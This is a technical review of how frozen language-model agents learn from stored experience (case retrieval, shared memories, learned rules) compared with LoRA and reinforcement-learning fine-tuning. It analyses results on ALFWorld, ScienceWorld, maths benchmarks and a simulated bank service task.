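Zhou and colleagues present the result on the seven datasets as a win over the best training-based system. But the trained systems all used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, while Memento used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are far stronger. The component tests show how much this matters, and the table gives their scores from the GPT-4o-mini judge. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields.

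| System | Seven datasets | SimpleQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 62.8 | 21.5 | 8.7 |
| o4-mini with tools | 60.7 | 84.8 | 15.8 |
| Planner added, no cases | 72.2 | 89.7 | 17.4 |
| Planner and cases (Memento) | 80.4 | 95.0 | 24.4 |

On the seven datasets, o4-mini scored 62.8 without tools, a planner or cases, while the trained model scored 60.5 with web search. Adding tools slightly lowered o4-mini's score, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that it had seen these public questions in training. Memento leads the trained model by 19.9 points with cases and 11.7 without them. On F1, the lead is 14.8 points with cases and 8.1 without. More than half of the lead therefore comes from stronger models, tools and planning. The comparison shows that a strong frozen model with a good set-up can beat a small trained one, but not whether retrieving cases works better than training.

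### How much do the cases add?

According to the component table, cases added 8.2 points on the seven datasets, 5.3 on SimpleQA and 7.0 on HLE. A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests a much smaller effect. They ran three versions of the agent for five rounds on the seven datasets to let the stores fill up.

| Round | No cases | Cases picked by similarity | Cases picked by the trained network |
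|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.65 | 79.84 | 80.46 |
| 2 | 80.93 | 81.87 | 82.84 |
| 3 | 82.62 | 83.09 | 84.10 |
| 4 | 83.53 | 84.03 | 84.85 |
| 5 | 84.47 | 84.85 | 85.44 |

The version with cases and a trained retriever improved by 5.0 points over the five rounds. But the version without cases improved by 5.8, even though it kept no record to learn from. The version with cases was never more than 1.9 points ahead, and by the fifth round it led by only one point.

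Zhou and colleagues do not explain why the version without cases improved. A question may have counted as solved once any round had solved it. If so, repeated attempts would raise the score without any learning, which would also explain why each version gained less from round to round. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the store filling up, since there were only about 3,000 tasks to collect, but gains shrank in the same way for the version without a store.

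The agent's score without cases also differs between the two experiments, at 72.2 in the component table and 78.65 in the first round here. If the same set-up can vary by six points between tables, the eight-point gain from cases is less certain. The cases seem to help by between one and eight points. A run with randomly picked cases would show how much of that gain depends on finding relevant ones, but none of the published tables includes such a run.

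The benefit of training the retriever is easier to measure, because the same table reports both versions that use cases. The trained network beat plain similarity in every round, but only by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Similar questions usually seem to call for similar plans in these datasets, so retrieving by similarity already worked well.

### Memento and reinforcement learning on the same model

*Beyond Experience Retrieval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more even comparison, giving Memento and direct training the same models and the same 5,000 maths problems. The direct training used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first try. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school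 students, and MATH500 and GSM8K are easier.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 40.7 | 38.0 | 78.4 | 93.2 |
| Trained with GRPO | 47.3 | 44.0 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Memento | 46.3 | 43.3 | 81.1 | 94.7 |
| Trained generator (SEAM) | 50.4 | 46.0 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, unchanged | 35.7 | 24.3 | 73.4 | 77.3 |
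| Trained with GRPO | 43.7 | 32.3 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Memento | 41.3 | 32.0 | 78.7 | 82.9 |
| Trained generator (SEAM) | 44.2 | 35.2 | 79.4 | 85.6 |

Retrieved cases gave a frozen model most of the improvement that training gave. On the Llama model, training scored higher on all four tests, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. On Qwen3-4B, training was about a point ahead on the two AIME tests, and Memento was ahead on the easier ones. But training lowered Qwen3-4B's scores on those easier tests, which suggests that a better training run could have done more. Overall, the two methods performed similarly, with training slightly ahead on the harder problems. This result is more modest than the 20-point lead over DeepResearcher, but it is a better comparison of the two methods because the underlying model is the same.

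Memento's main disadvantage in this test was speed. In a timing run on the Llama model, it took 3.93 seconds per problem, while the trained model took 0.81.

### Other components trained around a frozen model

The last line for each model in the table shows SEAM, Li and colleagues' own method. In SEAM, a small language model with 0.6 billion weights writes new advice for each problem instead of retrieving it from a store. The advice includes an analysis of the problem's difficulties, some lessons and a step-by-step plan. During training, the small model writes several versions of the advice for each problem, the frozen model tries to solve the problem with each version, and GRPO makes the small model more likely to write the more successful ones.

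Researchers have trained several other components in this way, with the frozen model's success as the reward.

- A query rewriter changes what the retriever searches for. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained a model with 770 million weights to turn a user's question into a better web search. It first imitated rewrites by ChatGPT that had led to correct answers, then learned from the answers that a frozen ChatGPT gave after reading the search results.
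- A prompt rewriter changes the user's request itself. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, trained small models to rephrase requests so that a frozen model's answers would score higher on a reward model.
- A skill library replaces stored cases with reusable instructions and code. After a failure, the agent in *Memento-Skills* works out which skill was most to blame and rewrites it. It keeps the new version only if it passes an automatic test. When a skill fails too often, the agent writes a new one.
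- A supervisor watches an agent at work and steps in. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained Qwen3-8B to follow a frozen search agent and send it notes of one to three sentences. Each note appears only for the agent's next action. A quick yes-or-no judgment, which takes 0.3 seconds, decides whether the moment is important enough to spend about 30 seconds writing one.

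The gains in the next table have different baselines and scales, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Component | Frozen model | Measured gain | Compared with training the frozen model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter (Ma and colleagues) | ChatGPT | 2.0 to 3.9 points more exact answers than plain retrieval | No |
| Prompt rewriter (Trivedi and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Won 58% and lost 29% of comparisons with the original request, on average | Yes; came close to RLHF on the reward model's score |
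| Experience generator (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B and a Llama 8B model | 5.9 and 8.4 points over the unchanged models, on average | Yes; ahead of GRPO by 3.7 and 0.9 points, on average |
| Skill library (*Memento-Skills*) | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 13.7 points on GAIA and 20.8 on HLE over the same agent without skill rewriting | No |
| Supervisor (Shen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 points of F1, with about one note per task | No |

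Adding a component may help even without training, because it gives the system an extra step. The supervisor shows the clearest benefit from training. Without training, Qwen3-8B's notes raised F1 by only 1.8 points. SEAM's small model lowered Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 from 38.0% to 37.4% before training and raised it to 46.0% afterwards. The query rewriter gained much less. It beat ChatGPT, which rewrote the queries from a simple prompt, by 1.6 and 1.4 points on two datasets and fell 0.3 points short on a third. Trivedi and colleagues compared the trained prompt rewriter only with leaving the request unchanged, so an untrained one might have won many of the same comparisons.

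Training seems to help more when the component writes text for the model than when it selects existing text. Memento's trained retriever gained at most one point over similarity, and the trained query rewriter, which also affects only what gets selected, gained at most one or two points over a prompted one. *Memento-Skills* used synthetic examples to train a retriever to choose skills by whether they would work. This raised the share of tasks where the first choice was suitable from 53% to 58%, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 79% to 80%, while rewriting the skills added 13.7 and 20.8 points. These results fit the limit that the mixture formula sets on reweighting existing texts, but the tasks and models differ too much between experiments for a firm conclusion.

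A component that writes can also do part of the task itself. Shen and colleagues' supervisor, Qwen3-8B, is a newer and stronger model than the agent it supervises, and it is instructed to name the exact search to run next. When it wrote notes as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.1 points. At that rate it may be making many of the decisions, so a fair test would also let Qwen3-8B search alone. There is also no direct comparison with training the agent, but a rough one is possible with DeepResearcher, a trained version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, which averaged 51.8 on the same seven datasets. Shen and colleagues' frozen agent scored 42.7 on its own, 49.4 with about one note per task and 59.8 with the most frequent notes. The two teams used different samples of questions and different search tools, so a gap of two or three points between their results means little.

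The supervisor worked surprisingly well with other agents. Without further training, it raised F1 by 15.8 points for a Llama agent, 12.0 for a Mistral agent and 5.9 for Phi-4. SEAM's advice also transferred, but less completely. A generator trained with Qwen3-4B raised the Llama model's AIME 2025 score by 27.9% relative to its original value, compared with 44.8% for a generator trained with the Llama model itself. This transfer is an advantage over fine-tuning for developers who expect to replace the frozen model every few months, because fine-tuning has to start again with each new model.

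Training a component also takes less compute than training the main model. SEAM took 53 GPU-hours to train, while GRPO on the full Llama model took 104, and SEAM adds only a tenth of a second to each problem. However, SEAM stores its lessons in the small model's weights, so removing a wrong one means retraining, as with fine-tuning. *Memento-Skills* avoids this by keeping its skills as ordinary files that a person can read, edit or remove.

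Those files help only if they apply to a later task. On HLE, where training and test questions came from the same eight subjects, the agent often reused a skill it had refined on one biology question for another. GAIA's questions have much less in common. The agent solved 91.6% of the 100 training questions after repeated attempts but 66.0% of the 65 test questions, where it didn't use most of the skills it had improved in training. Its 13.7-point lead on the test questions is a difference of about nine questions.

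## New kinds of task: retrieved experience against fine-tuning

*Memento-Skills* had trouble with unfamiliar questions, and a fine-tuned model can have similar trouble with kinds of task that its training data did not cover. Researchers call this difference between the tasks a system was prepared on and those it is later given distribution shift. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) measured how well retrieval and LoRA work under distribution shift, using the same small models for both.

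### Two simulated environments

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of a household. An agent reads a description of a room and a task, such as putting a candle in a drawer, then types one command at a time to move around or to open, pick up or use objects. The environment describes the result of each command. The agent succeeds if it finishes the task within 50 commands.

ALFWorld has six types of task. Ferraz and colleagues labelled three of them easy: moving an object, cleaning an object before putting it somewhere, and looking at an object under a lamp. They labelled the other three hard: heating an object before putting it somewhere, cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and moving two objects. ScienceWorld has 30 tasks from an elementary-school science curriculum. Its easy group includes melting substances and finding animals, and its hard group includes growing plants, testing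 conductivity and working out plant genetics.

Fine-tuning used only easy tasks. The tests used both new examples of those tasks and hard types of task. For instance, a model that had practised cleaning a plate might have to heat an egg. The prompt listed every command the environment accepts, including the one for heating, but the model had never trained on a task that required that command.

The training data were trajectories, which record every observation, command and outcome in an attempt. A script written for each environment produced them, about 1,750 for the easy ALFWorld tasks and 1,800 for the hard ones. The script solved 97.5% of the easy tasks and 62.2% of the hard ones, so the hard types were harder as well as new to the model.

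### Four ways to use past attempts

Ferraz and colleagues compared four conditions:

- **Retrieval alone (ExpRAG).** The frozen model gets the two stored trajectories most similar to its task, labelled as successes or failures.
- **LoRA alone.** The model trains on successful easy trajectories and gets no examples during the test.
- **LoRA with retrieval added.** The same trained model gets two retrieved trajectories during the test.
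- **LoRA trained with retrieval (ExpRAG-LoRA).** The model also gets retrieved trajectories during training, so it can learn to use examples instead of memorising solutions.

In the main comparison, the store was always matched, meaning it held examples of the same kind of task as the test. For hard test tasks, it held the script's attempts at other hard tasks. A mismatched store holds only examples of other kinds of task.

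The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved. The numbers in the model names are billions of weights, and the "1M" model is a version of Qwen adapted to very long contexts.

| Model | Test tasks | Retrieval alone | LoRA alone | LoRA with retrieval added | LoRA trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | Easy | 54.8 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Ministral 3-8B | Hard | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
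| Qwen 2.5-7B | Easy | 81.6 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Hard | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | Easy | 67.1 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 97.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | Hard | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Easy | 20.6 | 61.6 | 57.5 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Hard | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |

LoRA beat retrieval on easy tasks for every model, by 44 points for Ministral. Retrieval did better on hard tasks. Its 13-point lead with Ministral could be due to chance, since it amounts to only eight tasks out of 61 and a significance test gave a p-value of about 0.10. Its leads with the two Qwen models are much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance.

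Models trained with LoRA on easy tasks scored low on hard ones, but all except the standard Qwen did better than they had with neither training nor retrieval. Ministral's success rate on hard tasks rose from zero to 34.4%, and the long-context Qwen's rose from 3.3% to 23.0%. The standard Qwen's fell from 23.0% to 21.3%.

How much retrieval helps depends on the model. With two relevant examples in its context, frozen Gemma solved 4.9% of the hard tasks. After training with retrieved examples on easy tasks only, it solved 73.8% of the hard ones. The store already contained enough information to solve most of them, but the frozen model could not use it.

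The results on ScienceWorld's hard tasks were weaker:

| Model | Retrieval alone | LoRA alone | LoRA with retrieval added | LoRA trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 18.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 6.2 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Retrieval alone and LoRA alone scored within about three points of each other for every model, a difference of at most two tasks out of 64. Training with retrieved examples again helped the three larger models but made no difference for Gemma. Even on ScienceWorld's easy tasks, neither method was consistently better. Retrieval alone scored higher than LoRA alone for Ministral (43.5% to 38.8%) and Gemma, but lower for both Qwen models.

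### Matched and mismatched stores

Ferraz and colleagues tested how much the store's contents matter by giving the frozen Ministral model different stores and running it on hard ALFWorld tasks. Without retrieval, the model solved none of them.

| Store | One example | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks only | 5.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Hard tasks only | 33.9 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Both | 33.9 | 48.1 | 65.0 |

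Easy examples helped only a little, however many the model read. Adding them to a store of hard ones did not hurt performance, so the retriever evidently found the relevant examples. A developer can therefore keep examples of many kinds of task in one store, at least if the tasks are as easy to tell apart as these.

Using hard examples for easy tasks was a less serious mismatch. It raised Ministral's success rate from 8.2% to 36–40%, compared with 43–63% when the examples were easy. Ferraz and colleagues point out that hard ALFWorld tasks often contain easy ones. For example, a record of heating an egg and putting it on a table also shows how to find, carry and put down an object, but a record of moving a candle doesn't show how to use a microwave.

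### How many examples, and when to retrieve them

Using four examples instead of one raised the frozen Ministral model's overall score on ALFWorld from 39.3% to 64.2%. Each command took 1.03 seconds with four examples, against 0.43 with none, because the prompt was longer. But the agent needed an average of 26 commands per task instead of 48, so the total time for 134 tasks rose only from 46 to 59 minutes.

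On ScienceWorld, the overall score levelled off at about 34% after two examples. For hard tasks with a matched store, the published scores fall as examples are added, from 18.0% to 15.4% to 13.0%. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that extra examples can distract or conflict. However, two rows of their results may have been swapped. With four examples, the hard store appears twice as good as the easy store for easy tasks, the opposite of what they found in every other setting they tried on this model. Swapping the rows back would make the last figure 17.7% and nearly remove the decline.

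All these results use static retrieval, which picks examples once, based on the task description. Dynamic retrieval searches again before every command, using the attempt so far as the query, so that an agent that has just found the egg can retrieve an example of heating. With a matched store, dynamic retrieval raised Ministral's success on hard ALFWorld tasks by only 1 to 6 points. With the mixed store and four examples, it lowered success from 65.0% to 55.7%.

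Ferraz and colleagues attribute this to "context churn". The agent's earlier commands stay in the context, but the examples that led to them disappear, and the new examples may suit a different plan. Dynamic retrieval also requires more computation, since the software has to process the altered prompt again at every step.

The format of the examples can matter more than their number. The experiments stored trajectories as JSON, a structured format that labels each message. Presenting four examples as plain text instead lowered the standard Qwen model's score on ALFWorld from 83.6% to 1.5%, and Ministral's from 64.2% to 48.5%. A low score with retrieval may therefore reflect the format of the examples rather than their content.

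### Giving both methods the same examples

The main comparison on hard tasks was uneven because the retrieval store held 1,805 hard-task attempts that were not in LoRA's training data. Retrieval's lead there could mean that it generalises better from the same experience, or only that it can use examples that arrive after training. Other results from the study help separate these explanations.

The official ALFWorld test uses new rooms, but the training data cover all six types of task, so both methods have relevant examples. With Qwen 2.5-7B, LoRA solved 94.1% of the test tasks and retrieval with four examples solved 83.6%. LoRA even beat the 89.6% solved by the script that produced its training data. So fine-tuning made better use of the examples when there were plenty of the right kind at training time.

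Ferraz and colleagues also compared the methods when neither had any hard examples. They reran the hard ALFWorld tests with a store of easy trajectories, the same ones used to train LoRA. The Ministral figures below are averages of three runs, so they differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

| Model | Retrieval alone, easy store | LoRA alone | LoRA trained with retrieval, easy store | Retrieval alone, hard store |
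|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 8.7 | 31.1 | 41.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.6 | 21.3 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 54.1 | 21.3 | 50.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 29.5 | 23.0 | 60.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

With the same easy examples, LoRA generalised much better than retrieval on Ministral and Llama. Retrieval was clearly better only on the standard Qwen model, as it led by just four tasks on the long-context Qwen and two on Gemma. The standard Qwen result is also the hardest to interpret, because that model solved 29.9% of all ALFWorld tasks with no help, against 5.2% for the long-context version. Ferraz and colleagues suspect that the standard model's original training included ALFWorld or something close to it. If so, the easy examples may have helped it use what it had already learned.

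For Ministral and Llama, retrieval's lead on hard tasks depended entirely on having hard examples in the store, so these results don't support a broad claim that retrieval generalises better.

LoRA might also have done better with more training. The ALFWorld models were trained for ten passes through the data. In separate runs on Llama 3.1-8B, success on the hard types often kept rising well beyond ten passes, in some cases until the end of 50, even as the loss on held-out examples rose. A developer who stopped training when that loss began to rise would have missed the improvement.

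### A few examples after training

Being able to use late examples is still an advantage, because developers often can't predict what users will ask for. When a new kind of task appears, someone can record a few good attempts and add them to the store. These attempts will help as long as the environment still works as it did when they were recorded.

Retrieval needs few trajectories if they are relevant to the task. Ferraz and colleagues cut the store of hard ALFWorld trajectories from 1,805 to 15, five for each type of task. The frozen Ministral model still solved 36.1% of the hard tasks, compared with 44.3% using the full store and 8.7% using 1,748 easy trajectories. On ScienceWorld, 65 hard trajectories worked at least as well as all 1,254.

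The experiment did not retrain LoRA on the new examples, which would have completed the comparison. Judging by the official test, LoRA retrained on all 1,805 examples would probably beat retrieval. Retrieval would probably do better if there were only 15, as the prompt did in Zhao and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, though that comparison tested question answering rather than controlling an agent.

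The late examples can come from another model instead of a script written by experts. Ministral scored the same 44.3% when a much larger Qwen2.5 model produced the hard trajectories. The untrained Ministral's own attempts didn't help. It had failed all 61 hard test tasks, and it failed them all again when it could read those attempts.

### Training a model to use its store

LoRA trained with retrieval gave the best results on hard ALFWorld tasks for all four models in the main comparison. Training teaches the model how the environment works and how to follow an example, and retrieval supplies examples of the current task. Ministral trained this way solved 83.6% of the hard tasks with only 15 hard trajectories in the store, and 91.8% with the full store.

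It could also use failures. Its success rate rose from 30.6% with an empty store to 60.7% when the store held the untrained model's 61 failed attempts. Ferraz and colleagues see this as a sign that the model can learn from mistakes. But the failures came from the same tasks the model was about to try, so it may also have learned from them where to find things in that particular house. On ScienceWorld, the failures raised the score only from 3.1% to 4.7%.

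However, a model trained to rely on examples may do badly without them. On hard ScienceWorld tasks with an empty store, Ministral trained with retrieval solved 3.1%, while the version with ordinary LoRA solved 14.6%. Llama had a smaller gap in the same direction on ALFWorld. Training also takes longer, because every training example includes two others. For a developer who can't train the model, these results mainly show how much of the retrieved experience a frozen model may fail to use.

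### Trained agents when the tools change

Distribution shift can also occur when the tasks stay similar but the tools change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 lookup and calculation tools. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on good trajectories and the other with reinforcement learning using GRPO, then changed the test in several ways.

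| Change to the test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Questions and tools moved to medical services | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Adult ticket price is 0.1 of the original, not 0.5 | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| A tool replies that users should call a different one | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Tools have to run in the reverse order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

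After the move to medical services, the supervised version kept 72% of its accuracy and the reinforcement learning version kept 96%. "Fine-tuning" thus covers methods that generalise very differently, and the LoRA models in ALFWorld were trained only with supervised fine-tuning. A version trained by reinforcement learning might have done better on the hard tasks, though it would not have solved every problem. When the tool order was reversed, so that the agent had to look up a phone number from a name instead of a name from a phone number, both trained versions kept only about 48% of their accuracy.

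The test in which a tool names its replacement is the most relevant to steering, because the agent only has to follow an instruction in its context. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly each version switched tools, with 1 meaning immediately. The untrained model averaged 0.90 and the reinforcement learning version 0.99, but the supervised version averaged 0.21. It often continued as if the original tool had worked and made up the result. Its training examples contained only successful tool calls, so it was not trained to change its plan in response to a tool's reply. Supervised fine-tuning made the model much better at the task but harder to redirect with new text.

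Lv and colleagues largely fixed this by altering 30% of the training examples, adding errors, reworded tool names and requests that the agent should refuse. This removed nearly nine-tenths of the accuracy loss caused by the replacement notices and about two-thirds of the loss caused by reversing the tools. The remedy resembles LoRA trained with retrieval, since both use training examples that reward the model for using its context. The study did not include retrieval, so it can't show whether a frozen model with a good store would have handled the same changes better.

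### Stores shared across environments

A frozen agent that moves to a new environment may have no experience there, but other agents may have useful experience from elsewhere. In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets agents share this experience. Each agent has a local store for details such as where the kettle is. A global store holds procedures that should work anywhere, such as filling a kettle before heating it. To turn a local record into a global one, the software replaces specific objects with their roles and removes references to particular places.

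A procedure that worked once may have worked by luck, so the system requires some evidence before sharing it. Each episode can count once for or against a procedure. With n⁺ episodes for it, n⁻ against it and s in total, the score is

W = [n⁺ + z²/2 − z√(n⁺n⁻/s + z²/4)] / (s + z²)

where z is 1.645. This is the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true success rate that allows for a small number of observations. A procedure enters the global store if W is at least 0.35. One success out of one gives 0.27, which is too low. Two out of two gives 0.43, and three out of four gives 0.36, so both pass.

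Liao and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld rooms with new layouts. It raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 46.3% without a store to 82.8%, and Qwen3-32B's from 79.7% to 97.5%. GPT-4o-mini improved less, from 35.7% to 50.0%, barely above the 49.3% it reached with G-Memory, an earlier shared-memory system. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 13.8% to 30.5%.

The new layouts involved no new types of task, so this test used a matched store. The 97.5% is higher than the 94.1% that LoRA reached on ALFWorld's official test of unseen rooms, but it came from a model more than four times as large. That model also received a list of the commands available at each step, which Ferraz and colleagues withheld from their agents. They estimate that withholding the list lowered the performance of models without retrieval by about 15%.

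Most of the benefit in new rooms came from the shared procedures. Qwen3-32B solved 89.6% of the tasks there with only the local stores, 97.1% with only the global store, and 97.9% with both. Before each command, the system discarded records that conflicted with the current situation and ranked the rest by how well they fitted the goal and the stage of the task. When Liao and colleagues replaced this selection with a fixed set of five local and five global records, success in new rooms fell by 16 points, even though the agent had more text to work from.

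## A bank service agent that learns from verdicts and corrections

MemCo's agents learned in simulations that report success or failure after every attempt. A company's service agent also gets some feedback, such as when a customer confirms that a problem is solved or a colleague reopens the case and handles it properly. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether a frozen agent can learn from such feedback by storing short rules for later conversations. All three work for The Memory Company (Memco), which Taylor co-founded and which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment. They published the outcome of every trial, so others can check the totals.

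### The simulated bank

The experiment used τ-Banking, a benchmark that Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *τ-Knowledge*. It has 97 tasks, each a conversation with a bank customer played by another language model. A script gives the customer a goal and some fixed reactions, and the model improvises the rest. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, which the agent must search. Some of the agent's tools appear only in those documents, so it can't use them until it finds the right document. On average, a task depends on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. At the end, a program compares the bank's database with the correct final state, and the agent passes only if they match.

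In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The agent should check for open disputes and replacement cards, pay off a $75 balance, check whether the bank has recently tried to keep this customer, and record the reason for closing. The customer has had the card for three years, so the agent should then offer to waive the fee for a year. The customer will accept the waiver but never asks for it, so an agent that just closes the card as requested fails the task.

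### From feedback to rules

Tablan and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback, both given after the conversation ends. A verdict is only a pass or fail. If the agent failed, a correction also includes the full list of correct actions and a comparison with what the agent did.

The same frozen model then writes a rule of the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action". What it may write depends on the feedback:

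- After a success, it records the action that solved the problem.
- After a failure with only a verdict, it records what to avoid, since it doesn't know what would have worked.
- After a failure with a correction, it records the correct action. Software rejects the rule if it leaves out an important detail, such as a product name or an amount.

In later conversations, the agent decides when to search these rules, though a message at the start reminds it to search. Spark ranks the rules by relevance and by how agents rated them after earlier use, without a trained network like the one that chooses cases in Memento.

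The baseline was the same model with a word-matching search over the policy documents and no memory. Each condition with memory started with an empty store. The agent went through all 97 tasks once before starting the second of four rounds.

### Success over four rounds

| Model | Condition | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 4 | Average success per trial | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
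| Mistral Large | Document search only | 6 | 7 | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 5 | 14 | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 9 | 23 | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Document search only | 22 | 24 | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 26 | 48 | 39.7% | 62 |

Corrections raised Mistral's average by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7) and Sonnet's by 14.9 (8.8 to 21.1). Verdicts raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points (0.8 to 7.2). Tablan and colleagues did not test verdicts on Sonnet because they wanted to save money. The averages understate what the agents had learned by the end, because they include the first round, when the store held nothing about the current task.

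The first round also works as a control. The memory agents had extra tools and a longer prompt, either of which could have changed the score by itself. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, for example, Mitra and Saluja (2026) gave a small frozen model a note that contained no advice, and its score on new tool-use tasks rose by 4.5 points, more than it rose with lessons learned from practice. In the bank experiment, all conditions scored about the same in round 1, so the later gains must come mostly from the stored rules.

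Without memory, Mistral failed 84 of the 97 tasks in all four tries. With corrections, it solved 22 of those 84 at least once. Some of that is luck, because a task Mistral failed four times may still be one it occasionally gets right. Of the 13 tasks it did solve without memory, it solved eight only once. A standard estimate from these counts is that another four rounds without memory would have solved about five of the 84. Verdicts also led to five newly solved tasks, which is no better than chance. Corrections did far better than chance, but their results were uneven. Thirteen of the 22 tasks passed only once, and three of the 22 passed in the first round, before the agent had received any correction for them.

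### Do solved tasks stay solved?

Tablan and colleagues also measured the "hold rate", the share of tasks passed in one round that the agent passed again in the next. It was 0.88 with verdicts and 0.65 with corrections. At first sight, the agent seems to retain corrections less reliably than its own successes.

The two rates cover different tasks, though. Most of the tasks solved with verdicts were ones Mistral could sometimes solve without memory, while most of those solved with corrections were newly solved and presumably harder. In the published outcomes, the hold rates on tasks Mistral had sometimes solved without memory were 20 out of 22 with verdicts and 15 out of 20 with corrections. On newly solved tasks, the hold rate with corrections was only 13 out of 23. The numbers are small, and a difference of three or four repeats would close most of the gap on the easier tasks.

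A hold rate also needs a baseline, because an agent without memory repeats some of its successes on easy tasks. Mistral's hold rate was 0.65 with corrections and 0.61 without memory, which is little evidence of retention. Sonnet's rates of 0.83 with corrections and 0.70 without memory are better evidence.

### Why one early failure scores zero

The benchmark's own measure of reliability is the chance that an agent passes a task in every one of k trials. If it passed c of four recorded trials, the estimate for that task is

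(number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k trials from all 4)

Suppose an agent fails a task once, learns the rule and then passes three times. For k = 1, the task scores 3/4. For k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so it scores 1/2. For k = 3, only one of the four possible sets does, so it scores 1/4. For k = 4, the only set includes the failed first attempt, so the task scores 0, the same as if the agent had never solved it.

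This is why Mistral scored 3.1% (three of 97 tasks) on the four-out-of-four measure in all three conditions, even though corrections nearly tripled its average. The measure was designed for agents that don't change between trials. When an agent learns from its failures, the measure counts only tasks the agent passed before it had a lesson about them. Sonnet's score rose from 11.5% to 16.5% because the model passed more tasks in the first round and kept passing them.

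### Reading another model's store

Tablan and colleagues then froze the two stores built with corrections and gave each model access to the other's. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's store, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. Mistral did better with Sonnet's store than with its own, which had given an average of 17.0%. Its fourth round is a fairer comparison because its own store was nearly complete by then, and its success rate in that round was 23.7%. Sonnet did much worse with Mistral's store than with its own, which had raised its success rate to 49.5% by the fourth round.

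The two stores differed mainly in how many tasks their writers had solved. While building its store, Sonnet solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved unaided, and Mistral solved only seven that Sonnet never solved unaided. When each model read the other's store, Mistral passed 31% of trials on those 49 tasks and Sonnet passed 32% on the seven. Seven tasks are too few to establish that the rates are similar. Both models failed more than two-thirds of the trials, even though the store's writer had solved the tasks.

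Other experiments also found that text written by one model can help another. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with memories from other models, whether stronger or weaker, than with none, though each model did best with its own. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), lessons written by GPT-6 Astra for controlling robots more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but habits of fine control that Astra had never put into words did not carry over. This limit would apply to any written store.

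### General rules or stored answers?

Each task came up four times, so the store may have held answers to 97 particular questions rather than knowledge of how the bank works. Tablan and colleagues argue against this because the agent never sees the customer's script, the customer words things differently each time, and a rule helps only if the agent recognises that it applies. They also argue that rules that help a different model must be fairly general.

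The last argument is weak, because a stored answer can help any model that is asked the same question. For example, the agent in *MemRL* practised repeatedly on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have so little in common that it had to memorise specific solutions. *MemRL* then gave this store of solutions to other models, and Qwen3-235B's score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%.

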